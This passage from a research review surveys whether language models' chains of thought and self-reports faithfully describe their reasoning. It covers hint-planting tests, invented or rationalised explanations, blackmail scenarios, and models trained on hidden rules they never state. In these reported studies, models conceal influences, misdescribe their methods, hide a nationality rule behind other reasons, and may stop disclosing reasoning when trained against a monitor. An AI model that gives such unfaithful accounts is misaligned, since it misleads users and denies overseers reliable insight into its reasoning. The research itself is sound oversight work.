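Mehta and Datta (2026), in *Plans Fade Fast*, looked for a plan's influence in the model's activations. In each of 80 ALFWorld tasks, they asked Llama-3.1-70B for a step-by-step plan before its second action and then let it continue. They replayed each run with the same observations, thoughts and actions, but without the request and the plan. Just before each action, they compared the activations:

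distance = 1 − cos(h₁, h₂)

Here h₁ and h₂ are the activations with and without the plan in the history, and a distance of 0 means they point in the same direction. Averaged over 15 layers, the distance fell 4.1-fold, from 0.453 at the first action after the plan to 0.110 at the second. In the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, it fell from 0.382 to 0.068.

Mehta and Datta name several confounds, so the result doesn't establish that the model forgets its plan almost at once. Besides the plan, the two histories differ in length, token positions and conversation structure. The replayed thoughts also come from a model that had seen the plan. If the agent wrote "next I will heat the tomato", that sentence carries part of the plan into both histories, and the distance doesn't reflect its influence. The test also doesn't show whether the agent would have acted differently without the plan, because the researchers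 discarded what the model wrote in that version.

The drop isn't universal either. In an exploratory test on 15 tasks with Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, the distance grew over the run to about 0.13.

A separate experiment tested how an agent's success changes when software shortens its history. Llama-3.1-70B succeeded in 56.7% of runs with its full history, and in 22.0% when the software kept only the system prompt and the last four messages. When the software also kept the plan, the success rate was 20.7%. The records needed to estimate the uncertainty are missing, but keeping the plan clearly didn't restore performance. A plan is of limited use to an agent that can no longer see which steps it has taken.

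Reminders did help coding agents in *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 21,120 runs under eight settings. The standard plan, written by developers, was to find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, patch it and validate the patch. Repeating this plan every five steps improved success for all four models. Reminders may have helped more here because these agents kept the rest of their context, which can fill up with file contents and error messages.

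### Changing a plan and abandoning it

An agent that departs from its plan may still have described it accurately. Suppose it plans to look for a tomato in the fridge, but on the way sees one on the countertop and takes it. The program that Oota and colleagues used would count this run as a failure, because no action matches the step of going to the fridge. Most of DeepSeek's ALFWorld plans were also sequential, a type that explicitly allows revision. The percentages in the table therefore mix sensible changes with broken commitments, so they are not rates of unfaithfulness.

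*What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) instructs a judge model to look for revised plans as well as the original, and to check whether the agent followed them. An omitted step counts against the agent even if the final result is good. This is a sensible way to assess an agent's account of its plans, because a reader can still tell what the agent is doing if it announces a new plan and follows it, whereas an unannounced change makes the old plan misleading, even if the agent had a good reason for it.

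Liu and colleagues found that GPT-5 mini often skipped reproducing the bug on easier problems, where the issue description probably contained enough information to locate the bug, and followed the plan more closely on harder ones. This is reasonable engineering, but a user who had read only the plan would wrongly believe that the agent had reproduced the bug.

### Following a plan for other reasons

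Even when an agent's actions match its plan, the plan may not have caused them. With no plan, Devstral-small, a model specialised in coding, still went through the four standard phases in most runs, presumably because of its training. Changing the plan gives better evidence of its influence. When Liu and colleagues removed only the reproduction step, Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini reproduced bugs less consistently than they did with no plan, so the plan had some influence. But when the researchers moved reproduction after the patch, Devstral-small still reproduced bugs first.

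The reasons an agent gives for a plan need to be tested separately. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, had the model gpt-oss-20b move through a small grid to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. They interrupted its reasoning at many points and forced it to choose a direction. Its preference typically settled about halfway through the reasoning. In 753 decisions, the text contained an explicit commitment to a direction. In nearly all of these, the preference had settled before that commitment, by a median of 523 tokens.

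Inserting reasoning from a different decision changed the agent's choice, so the reasoning did affect it. But a reason that first appeared after the agent's preference had settled can't have produced that preference, even if the agent then did exactly what it said it would do.

A model's stated motives are harder to check than its stated plans. *Thought Branches* (2025) examined scenarios in which models sometimes resort to blackmail, and regenerated sentences in their reasoning to see how the rate of blackmail changed. Sentences about self-preservation had little effect. So a model could say it will blackmail someone to protect itself, and then do so, even though writing down the motive contributed almost nothing. Self-preservation could still be a cause, because the motive could act through the model's activations whether or not the model writes it down.

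## When a model says how it reached an answer, is it right?

A model could add two numbers in more than one way, so addition is a convenient place to compare its explanation with its method. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model that planned the "rabbit" line, to add 36 and 59, and traced the features behind its answer. They found two paths working in parallel.

The first path estimates the size of the sum. Features for adding a number near 57 activate a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which activates a feature for sums near 92. The second path finds the last digit. Features for a number ending in 9 activate a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. This feature works like an entry in a memorised addition table and promotes answers ending in 5. The only number close to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

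When the researchers asked Haiku how it got 95, it wrote that it had added the ones to make 15, "carried the 1", and then added the tens. They traced the answer in this conversation too and found the same features as before, with no sign of carrying.

The explanation is easy to believe because the arithmetic is valid, the result is right, and schools teach this method. Part of it is true, since Haiku did look up what 6 and 9 make, but the 9 in 95 came from the estimate, not from a carried 1. Lindsey and colleagues point out that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, whereas it adds by whatever method training happened to produce.

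Experiments that change the features support the trace. Haiku uses the same table entry, for 6 + 9, when it completes the year in a certain journal citation. Replacing that feature with one for 9 + 9 changed the year from 1995 to 1998. Other models also add in ways that schools don't teach. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as positions on a helix and use these positions to add. The circuit in Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator* computes several remainders of the sum in parallel. For 6 + 8, it finds the remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10, which are 0, 4 and 4.

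Haiku had to answer in one word, so it couldn't write out any intermediate steps. If it had written the carrying steps first, the same description might have been true.

### Omission, invention and rationalisation

Haiku's carried 1 is an *invention*, because the account describes a step that never happened. An account is unfaithful by *omission* when it leaves out something that influenced the answer, even if everything it includes is true. In a *rationalisation*, something other than the stated reasoning settles the answer first, and the model then writes reasoning that leads to it. A single account can combine all three.

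Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku a problem it couldn't solve, which required the cosine of 23,423, and found that it invented a method in one version and rationalised an answer in another. In the first, the model claimed to have used a calculator. It had none, and the researchers found no sign of a real calculation in the trace, so it probably guessed, although the tracing method can miss things. In the second, the user claimed to have worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The last step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so the model divided 4 by 5 to get a cosine of 0.8, then wrote its reasoning as if it had found the cosine first and used it to reach 4.

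When the researchers suggested a different answer, Haiku's reasoning reached that answer instead. On a problem that needed only the square root of 64, which Haiku can calculate, it got 8 whatever they suggested. Changing the suggestion can therefore expose a rationalisation without access to the model's activations.

### Planted hints

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues tested chains of thought from GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 by adding hints to the prompts. In one version, the correct answer to every example question in the prompt was (A). The models then tended to choose (A) for new questions and argue for it without mentioning the pattern. Turpin reports in a summary, *Unfaithful Explanations in Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2023), that hints towards wrong answers reduced accuracy by as much as 36%, averaged over 13 tasks.

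The reasoning was often normal until near the end, where a caveat or mistake turned it towards the hinted answer. Turpin takes this as a sign that the models planned ahead only to a limited extent.

This test detects whether an explanation omits one known influence. It also gives good evidence of rationalisation, because the model argues for a different answer when the hint changes. But as Turpin notes, passing the test is necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. A model could mention the hint and still misdescribe the rest of how it reached its answer.

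In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic repeated the test on two reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. The hints included a Stanford professor's opinion and an answer hidden in the question's metadata. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. For the group of hints that included answers from unauthorised access to a system, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. The chains that left out the hint were substantially longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

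In a further experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The models learned to choose these answers in over 99% of cases, but in most scenarios they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. They often made up reasons why the wrong answer was right.

### What the tests find in 2026

Recent models mention hints more often in some tests, though the tests have also changed. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) 498 multiple-choice questions with hints towards wrong answers. By the strictest of the scoring methods Young compared on these runs, the overall acknowledgement rate was 69.7%. Rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The type of hint made a large difference to the rate, while a model's size did little to predict it.

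| What the hint tells the model | Chains that acknowledge it |
|---|---|
| It chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone took this answer from the key without authorisation | 79.4% |

DeepSeek R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, nearly double its 39% in the Anthropic test. Young's hints were more explicit and the judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgements, so the higher score isn't good evidence that the model improved, although the company may have updated it.

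People who read only a model's final answer are much less likely to see it acknowledge a hint. In a rougher count based on keywords, Young found that about 87.5% of chains of thought acknowledged a hint, compared with 28.6% of final answers. GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged hints in 93% of its chains of thought and none of its final answers.

Dhoot, in *LLM CoTs Remain Monitorable When Being Unfaithful Requires Computation* (2026), tested 11 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 60 questions that each model could usually answer. Dhoot measured how often a model followed a simple hint to a wrong answer without disclosing the hint, then subtracted how often it chose that answer with no hint. The difference ranged from 3 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B to 38 for GPT-5.5. These figures are shares of all runs, so they aren't comparable with Young's, which cover only runs where the hint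 changed the answer.

Testing the newest commercial models is harder because outsiders can't see their full reasoning. *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* (2026) notes that Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, Claude Fable 5, and all the GPT and Gemini models it covers show only a summary. The summary may leave out a hint that the full reasoning mentions, which could explain part of GPT-5.5's high figure.

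Information also reaches agents differently from hints in a quiz. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, gave 15 open-weight models questions where a user's opinions could sway the answer, such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees. The opinions appeared either in the user's message or in a tool call's result, and either as a plain summary or as raw material such as emails.

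Answers matched the user's preference in 43% to 58% of cases, depending on the condition. In those cases, every model was less likely to write that it was tailoring its answer when the opinions came through a tool, by 8 to 77 percentage points. The same was true when the model had to infer the opinions from raw material. Checking whether a model writes that it is tailoring its answer is a stricter test for omission than checking whether it mentions the opinions, because a chain of thought can mention an opinion without recording any decision to act on it. Agents get much of their information through tools, so tests that put every hint in the user's message may overstate how much agents disclose.

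Chains of thought can also be unfaithful when no hint has been planted. *Would this change your answer? (2026)* tested Qwen3-8B on ordinary user prompts. In one case, the model's chain attributed its choice of the cartoon *Phineas and Ferb* to the show's fame, which the researchers count as asserting the wrong cause. In other cases, the chain asserted nothing false but omitted what a reader would need to predict what the model did. A test that only checks for the use of a planted hint would miss both problems.

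### The case that a chain of thought is not an explanation

In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue that people should not treat a chain of thought as an explanation without further checks. They call a chain faithful if its reasoning is sound, it contains steps that the answer depends on, and it includes all the relevant causes. They estimate that about a quarter of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought also treated them as a way to interpret models.

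Part of their argument is that a model computes in parallel but writes in sequence. To divide 24 by 3, it might recall the answer as a fact, recognise it from the eight times table and calculate it, all at once. They argue that a single narrative can capture at most one of these paths. This helps explain why chains of thought are incomplete, but it doesn't mean they must be false. For example, the sentence "I estimated the size and separately worked out the last digit" would describe Haiku's parallel method quite well.

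They also argue that models have redundant paths to the same answer. If a model writes "144 = 12 × 12" while finding the square root of 144, deleting that step may not change the answer, because the model can also recall the root directly. The written step may then have contributed nothing. But redundancy also weakens the deletion test, because the model may have used the step when it was there and switched to another path only after the researchers removed it.

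Some chains of thought contain errors that don't carry through to the answer. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model that calculates the longest side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct value of 13 without noting the change. Anyone following the written steps would get a different answer, so the model must have done some of the computation outside the written steps.

Barez and colleagues acknowledge that much of the evidence on internal mechanisms comes from smaller models, but tests with filler tokens now show hidden computation in large ones. Filler tokens are meaningless text, such as a string of dots, that gives a model more positions at which to compute before it answers. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), filler raised Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy from 61.7% to 91.7% on one task and from 65.7% to 72.8% on multiplication. GPT-5.2 gained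 little on the first task and nothing on the second. These results show that useful computation can take place without any readable reasoning, though they don't show that readable reasoning has no effect on the answer when a model does write it.

Researchers still disagree about how much a model's written reasoning affects its answers. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes work from Subbarao Kambhampati's laboratory in which replacing correct reasoning text with incorrect or irrelevant text did not reduce a model's performance on a formal task. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told the magazine that the company's model reasons as a person would, and pointed to the chain of thought OpenAI had released for a mathematical proof. But OpenAI had released a rewritten summary, so readers can't tell from it whether the model relied on the original text to produce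 the proof.

### When the model needs the text

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that hint tests confuse an incomplete account with an unfaithful one. They tested whether a chain can carry a hint's influence without mentioning it. Let x be a question and xₕ the same question with a hint, and let c and cₕ be the chains that the model writes for each. If p is the probability of the hinted answer, then, averaged over questions:

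direct effect = p(xₕ, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, cₕ) − p(x, c)

In the test for the indirect effect, the model gets the reasoning that the hint produced but not the hint itself. With a professor's opinion as the hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on every task, and it also appeared in several tests of two larger models. So these chains of thought did affect the answers, but they still leave out why the reasoning went the way it did. Turpin separates the explanation, which is all a reader can see, from whatever caused the model to write it.

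Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many chains for each question and found that, in some settings, the chance of at least one mentioning the hint rose steeply with the number of samples. With the professor hint, it approached 90% for one small model after 16 samples. This is weaker evidence, because a user normally reads one chain, and a model that mentions the hint in only 10% of its chains would have an 81% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 independent samples.

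METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) replies differently. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, treats the chain of thought as a scratchpad and argues that it should be most informative when the model can't do the task without it. Its researchers gave Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3 235B mathematics problems that were too hard for them, along with clues to the answers, so a correct answer showed that the model had used the clue. Some clues took several steps to work out. The researchers classed a clue as requiring a chain of thought if, without one, the model assigned a probability of 1% or less to the correct answer.

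In 21,272 runs with such clues, METR found only three in which a model plausibly neither showed its main steps nor mentioned the clue. This is strong evidence that the models wrote down the work they needed to do. It is weaker evidence that they were truthful about why they did that work. For example, if the clue is "7 + 8 * 2", a model that works through to 23 passes this test even if it falsely claims to have seen the multiplication in a dream. When METR counted an explanation as faithful only if it mentioned the clue, the models were not reliably faithful, even with complex clues.

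An omission may also matter less to someone monitoring the model than to someone who wants to know its reasons. A second model that saw only the problem, the chain of thought and the answer identified 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and correctly classified 96.2% of those that didn't. However, METR had used an unusual prompt to make the models rely on the clues, because Claude Sonnet 3.7 otherwise ignored many of them.

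Dhoot found similar results with harder hints. One hint gave the correct answer as (X + D) mod 4, with letters numbered from A = 0, so the answer was (23 + 3) mod 4 = 2, or C. Models followed hints like this without disclosing it at most 5 percentage points more often than they chose the same answer without the hint. When they did follow one, they usually worked it out openly. They may have ignored the other hints because they couldn't decode them or because they preferred to solve the question, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

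Which tasks need written reasoning also depends on the model. Most of Dhoot's models needed it to multiply multi-digit numbers, but GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 did not. Even when models could decode a hint without writing out the steps, they mentioned the hint in more than 70% of the cases where they followed it. Dhoot warns that models could stop disclosing this work if developers trained them against a monitor.

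## Can a model report a goal or rule that training gave it?

When researchers plant a hint, they know one influence on the model's answer but not the rest of the computation. For a stricter test, they can fine-tune a model until it follows a goal or rule they chose, then ask it what it is doing. Since they know what they trained, they can mark its answer right or wrong.

Researchers first write hundreds or thousands of examples of behaviour that fits the rule, none of which states it. After training the model on these, they check that it follows the rule in new cases. They then ask about the rule in a fresh conversation that contains none of the model's past choices, so the model can't infer the rule by rereading its own behaviour. A correct answer must then come from the changes training made to the parameters or from a guess. To measure guessing, researchers can ask the untrained version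 of the model the same question.

The model may also learn something other than the intended rule. In *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*, Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024) trained models to label short strings of words by rules such as "contains the word 'lizard'". They note that a model could pass every test while using the rule "contains 'lizard' or 'zyrpluk'", where "zyrpluk" is a made-up word. Testing with awkward inputs, such as misspelled versions of the key word, reduces this risk but can't remove it.

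### Reporting tendencies and goals

In *Tell Me About Yourself*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models on examples of choices, such as between a guaranteed reward and a 50% chance of a larger one. The examples consistently favoured the gamble but never labelled it as risky. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, when the researchers later asked a trained model about its predisposition in choosing between lotteries, it answered "Risk-seeking".

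Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated this test and two others from the same work on open models. Gemma 2 9B described itself correctly in every answer after training on risky choices. A 32B coding model trained to write insecure code gave self-aware answers 82% to 85% of the time.

The remaining test comes closest to testing a goal. The model played a game in which it had to get the user to say a secret word, such as "ring", without saying the word or revealing its aim. The researchers then asked it which word it wanted the user to say, sometimes offering ten options and sometimes asking for a film title that contained the word. Gemma 2 27B gave answers that fitted the secret word 56% to 72% of the time, depending on the word and the training method. So a model can sometimes report a goal that it has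 only ever acted on.

Guessing probably explains little of the result. When the researchers steered a model along the direction learned for the wrong task, it gave self-aware answers only 10% to 22% of the time, even though some of the questions are easy to guess, such as "Do you write secure or insecure code?", which has only two answers.

A model's description of itself can also change when its behaviour does. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) trained GPT-4.1 models on data known to make a model broadly harmful (wrong answers to trivia questions can be enough), and then on data known to reverse the change. The harmful models rated themselves significantly more harmful than the original or realigned models did.

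One would expect this if the report depended on the state it describes, but Morris and Plunkett (2025) point out in *Tests of LLM Introspection Need to Rule Out Causal Bypassing* that training may produce the behaviour and the correct report separately. A model might store "I am risk-seeking" as a fact about itself, and would keep reporting it even if its choices became cautious. Betley and colleagues raised the same doubt about their own result. The realignment experiment doesn't settle the question, because the second round of training could have changed the stored fact along with the behaviour. A report based on a stored fact can still be correct, but it is more likely to be wrong in situations that training didn't cover.

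### Reporting the weights in a decision

"Risk-seeking" is a very coarse description. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested whether models could report something more exact. They invented preferences for 100 characters, each of whom chose between one type of thing. Macbeth, for instance, was shopping for a condo. Every option had five attributes, such as ceiling height and floor area, and the character preferred the option with the higher score:

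score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + w₄a₄ + w₅a₅

Here each *a* is the value of an attribute on a common scale, and each *w* is the weight the character gives it. The researchers drew the weights at random between −100 and +100, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones, and the model could not guess his weights from common sense.

They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each character, without showing them the weights. The models learned the preferences well. The weights inferred from their new choices correlated with the intended ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o mini. In separate conversations, the researchers told the models to imagine making such a choice, but to give only the weights they were using. The table shows how well these reports correlated with the weights inferred from the trained models' choices.

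| Model giving the report | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Before any of this training | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After training on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training on self-report | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The first row rules out guessing as the main explanation. A correlation of 0.54 is still modest, since the reported weights account for about 29% of the variation in the actual ones. At 0.74, they account for about 55%.

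For the further training, the researchers gave the models the correct weights for half of the characters and tested them on the other half, then swapped the halves, so the models couldn't have memorised the answers. Their reports also improved for 100 new characters whose preferences the researchers had not trained, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o mini. These reports could more easily have been guesses, because a model's untrained idea of which cereal Jean Valjean would buy probably rests on common sense, which could also produce a fairly accurate report.

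Reporting weights is more informative than predicting an answer, because a model could predict the answer by working it out. But Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspected, because training on the choices might also have taught them to give matching reports.

### Following a procedure and misdescribing it

A weight is one ingredient of a decision, whereas a plan is a series of steps. Ryd (2026), in *LLMs Struggle to Verbalize Their Internal Reasoning*, tested whether models could describe a whole procedure. Ryd trained Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-20b on four tasks, which they had to solve without writing any reasoning first:

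- *Sorting*: put four to eight numbers in increasing order.
- *Subtracted table lookup*: use two tables to turn a pair of symbols into a colour.
- *Hot Square Capture*: play an invented game on a 4 × 4 board.
- *Chess puzzles*: give the first move of the solution.

The lookup is the clearest test. Suppose the first table lists α as 14 and δ as 5, and the second lists 9 as green and 19 as red. The model gets both tables and the pair "α, δ", and must answer with a colour. It has to subtract the smaller number from the larger, then look up the result, 9, in the second table to get green. The instructions never mention subtraction, so the model must learn that step from the examples.

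Every example has new tables, so the model can't memorise which symbols go with which colour, and Ryd checked that the model could handle unfamiliar tables. The model might calculate the difference in an unusual way, as Claude 3.5 Haiku does with sums, but it needs the difference to reach the right colour. An account that leaves out the subtraction therefore almost certainly omits a step the model took. It is much harder to say what a correct account of a chess move should contain.

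Ryd asked the models to justify each answer right after giving it and, except in chess, to explain the rules in a separate conversation. Claude Haiku 4.5, which had the real rules, judged the replies. The models got better at all four tasks, but they could state the rule only for sorting, and not reliably. Sometimes they claimed to sort the numbers as text, by length and then alphabetically. On the other three tasks, they made up reasons.

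In Hot Square Capture, each player has one piece, which moves one square at a time along a row or column. A piece can capture only when it starts from a "hot" square, and the hot squares form a checkerboard pattern. One model explained that a move was valid if the square between the two pieces was hot. It had learned that hot squares matter, but either hadn't learned what they do or couldn't state it.

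This failure is weaker evidence than the one on the lookup. Ryd's data has only 480 positions of the game, so a model could perhaps learn a good move for each without learning the capture rule, and then it would have no rule to report. The chess result is also hard to interpret, because the models became worse at writing anything coherent about chess during the long training on moves. They may have known their reasons but lost the ability to explain them.

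### Reasoning aloud during training

The models might have failed because they never had to put their reasoning into words. Ryd therefore also trained both models on Hot Square Capture with reinforcement learning, letting them reason freely before each move. They learned to play, but their reasoning was incoherent or illegible, and they still couldn't explain the rules or their moves. Llama had earlier written that it didn't know the rules, but now it stated false ones. The other model, gpt-oss-20b, still wrote that it didn't know them.

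Ryd had expected the reasoning to become coherent. But the reward depended on the move, not on the quality of the reasoning.

*Do Models Say What They Learn?* (2025) describes a similar result with a much simpler rule. This preliminary study trained Qwen 2.5 7B to assess loan applications, rewarding it for approving every Canadian and rejecting every American. The model wrote its reasoning before each recommendation. After training, its recommendations followed this rule on about 99.5% of 2,000 new applications, but it never gave nationality as a reason. It used the word "Canadian" or "American" in 43.9% of its responses, about as often as before training, usually to summarise the application.

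The reasons the model did give varied with the applicant. In one pair of applications that differed only in nationality, expenses exceeded income by $1,090. The model treated this as a minor concern for the Canadian and as a sign of financial strain for the American.

The researchers then tested whether this reasoning affected the recommendation. They took 1,200 cases in which the reasoning didn't mention nationality, kept the reasoning, and switched the nationality in the application. About 85% of the recommendations stayed the same. When they deleted the second half of the reasoning and let the model rewrite it, only about 37% stayed the same. The model's nationality rule therefore worked largely through text about income and job security. A commenter on the study suggests that nationality determines the decision at once, the model then generates reasoning to justify it, and the final recommendation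 is based on that reasoning. The results fit this explanation too, and in either case the reasoning would mislead readers about why the applicant was rejected.

Qwen is a chat model, so its earlier training may have discouraged it from openly judging people by nationality. That can't be the whole explanation, because the model also seldom mentioned several more acceptable criteria, such as occupation, after learning to decide by them. The main exception was a rule based on having more income than expenses, and the model already tended to discuss income and expenses.

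The loan study shows only what a model volunteers, which may be less than it can report. Betley and colleagues asked about risk in a fresh conversation, but the loan researchers didn't ask their trained model about its loan decisions that way. If they had, it might have correctly described how it makes them.

### Why can models report some rules and not others?

A model can state the correct rule by guessing. Ryd also trained a version of the lookup in which the model had to add the two numbers. The model then stated the correct rule a substantial fraction of the time, but it had guessed addition about as often before training. Increasing order is likewise the first rule that most people would think of for sorting numbers. Guessing could therefore account for all of the correct rules in Ryd's experiments, though not for accurate reports of the random weights that Plunkett and colleagues used.

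Another explanation, from a commenter on Ryd's post, is that a model can learn a rule either as a trait of the character it plays or just as a habit of prediction. A model that learns to pick the riskier lottery may also learn to describe itself as a risk-taker, because that is a familiar kind of person. A model that learns to turn symbols into numbers and subtract them may not learn a matching self-description, because no familiar kind of person does that.

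Evidence from inside a model partly supports this. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-of-Context Reasoning* that training Gemma 3 12B on risky or safe choices mostly added one direction to its activations, whatever the text was about. The direction was nearly the same for a passage on the Battle of Trafalgar and a choice from the training data. After training on safe choices, the words closest to this direction included "cautious" and "lowering". Training seems to have strengthened a concept that the model could already talk about.

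However, models can sometimes report procedures too. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024) trained GPT-3.5 on the inputs and outputs of 19 simple functions with random six-letter names. When asked what a named function computes, the model could write correct Python definitions for most of the simple ones, such as x + 14. In a further test, it correctly defined functions like x + 883, which it is unlikely to have guessed. It gave the same definitions much less often when asked about a different function. A function isn't a personality trait, so the commenter's explanation can't be complete.

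Models don't reliably report their traits either. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained many quirks into models, such as bringing up tidal pools in any conversation. When they asked Qwen3 models open questions about unusual behaviour, the models described the quirk less than 10% of the time. Questions about risk are much easier, because "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" mentions the trait the model needs to consider. Someone who doesn't know which trait to look for can't ask a question that specific.

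Whether a model can report a procedure may depend more on the procedure's complexity than on whether it is a trait. GPT-3.5 struggled with functions that combined multiplication and addition, and the lookup's subtraction comes between two other steps. But a model can also fail to report simple rules. Sherburn and colleagues trained GPT-3 to follow ten rules like the one about "lizard" with at least 95% accuracy, and it stated none of them correctly in 200 attempts, even with labelled examples in the prompt. After further training on correct explanations, it still scored zero on seven of the ten. GPT-3 was probably bad at putting rules into words. In a separate test, where models had to work out rules from examples in the prompt, it described 7% correctly and GPT-4 described 72%.

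### Model size and where training stores a rule

Ryd's two models are small, and larger ones might do better. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* repeated the experiment with random weights on Qwen3 models from 0.6B to 32B parameters. All of them learned to make the right choices, with correlations of around 0.9, but only the 32B model began to report the weights it had learned. The 4B and 8B models reported weights that correlated negatively with the ones they used.

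Size isn't decisive, though, because Gemma 2 9B perfectly reported its preference for risk. Small models may also contain information that they don't report. Shenoy and colleagues trained a small add-on, called an adapter, on models with known behaviours and then attached it to models with other behaviours. With the adapter, a 0.6B model described its trained behaviour in 37.7% of answers and a 14B model in 77.3%. Without it, larger models did no better than smaller ones. The adapter also makes models report behaviours they don't have, so its output needs checking. When they applied an adapter to a model with a hidden motivation, the model reported 16 of its 52 trained habits but never the goal behind them.

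Ryd suggests that the models' knowledge may have been too narrow to use outside the trained task. For example, models that could sort a list did notably worse at inserting a new number into a sorted one. If a model can't apply its rule to a slightly different problem, it is unsurprising that it can't answer questions about the rule.

The best evidence for this kind of explanation comes from experiments that keep the rule the same and change only the training. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, a 32B model made good choices early in training, when the weights it used had a correlation of 0.82 with the intended ones. But the weights it reported had a correlation of only 0.25 with those it used. After three times as much training, the first correlation had risen modestly to 0.92, while the second had jumped to 0.83, although the model was never trained in self-report. A 14B model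 couldn't report its weights after normal training, but it reported them much better when the researchers trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers.

Wang and colleagues found something similar with the function 3x + 2. Gemma 3 12B could hardly describe the function after they trained all its layers, but described it well after they trained only a single early layer. They think training one layer probably avoids overfitting, where a model fits its training examples too closely to use what it has learned elsewhere. The explanation in the Qwen3 study is that a model can report a preference only if the preference is stored early enough in the network for the later layers, which put things into words, to use it.

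Both explanations imply that a model's failure to report a rule may reflect how the researchers trained the rule more than whether a model could ever describe it. Neither study tried a procedure with a hidden middle step, so we don't know whether a model trained in this way could report the subtraction in Ryd's lookup.

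## How can faithfulness be tested from behaviour alone?

When researchers train a rule into a model, they can check the model's account of the rule against the rule itself. They have no known rule to check against when the behaviour came from ordinary training, and outsiders usually can't see a commercial model's activations. Outsiders can only change the input and observe the output, but this is enough to test many explanations, because a reason implies how the model would behave on other inputs. If a model writes that it rejected a loan application because of the applicant's debts, it should be more likely to approve the same application without the debts, and changing the applicant's name should make no difference.

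Planted hints can test faithfulness from behaviour alone, but they check only one influence, and only when the model follows the hint. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that hint tests are losing their value because newer models increasingly ignore the hints. That seems overstated, since Dhoot's hints still swayed GPT-5.5, but hint tests do become less informative as models get harder to mislead.

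### Removing the words a model calls decisive

Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, asked models for explanations that could be checked against their later answers. In their example, Llama 2 70B rejects a candidate with a biology degree for a senior software job. The user asks it to edit the résumé, in five words or fewer, so that it would say yes, and it changes the degree to computer science. The researchers then submit the edited résumé in a new conversation, since in the old one the model might say yes only because the user had just asked for a résumé that would get a yes. The model says yes in the new conversation, so the explanation passes.

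This is a *self-consistency check*. Madsen and colleagues also asked models to list the words they needed to reach an answer, or to blank those words out. An explanation passed if the model answered "unknown" when it saw the text without those words.

The results for five open models on four tasks were patchy. In judging whether film reviews were positive, Llama 2 did best when it edited the review, Mistral when it listed words, and Falcon 40B when it blanked them out. Llama 2 70B's lists of words were faithful on two other tasks but not on the reviews. These models are old, but *Mind the Gap*, which tested models with up to 70B parameters, also reports that the edits models propose don't always change their answers. (*Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) uses the same checks to measure the effects of training.)

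A model can pass these checks too easily. It would pass by blanking out the whole review, although Madsen and colleagues did not see this happen. It can also pass by making a sensible edit without any self-knowledge, because almost anyone would guess that a computing degree helps with a software job. Madsen and colleagues accept that a model could pass by imitating people well enough both when it judges and when it explains. The check also shows only that the edit was enough to change the answer. Ten more years of experience might have changed it too, so the edit may reveal little about why the model answered no.

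### Changing the input and reading the explanation

Researchers can instead choose the edits themselves. Pepa Atanasova and colleagues introduced a test of this kind in 2023. They insert a word into the input, and if the answer changes but the new explanation doesn't mention the word, they count the explanation as unfaithful.

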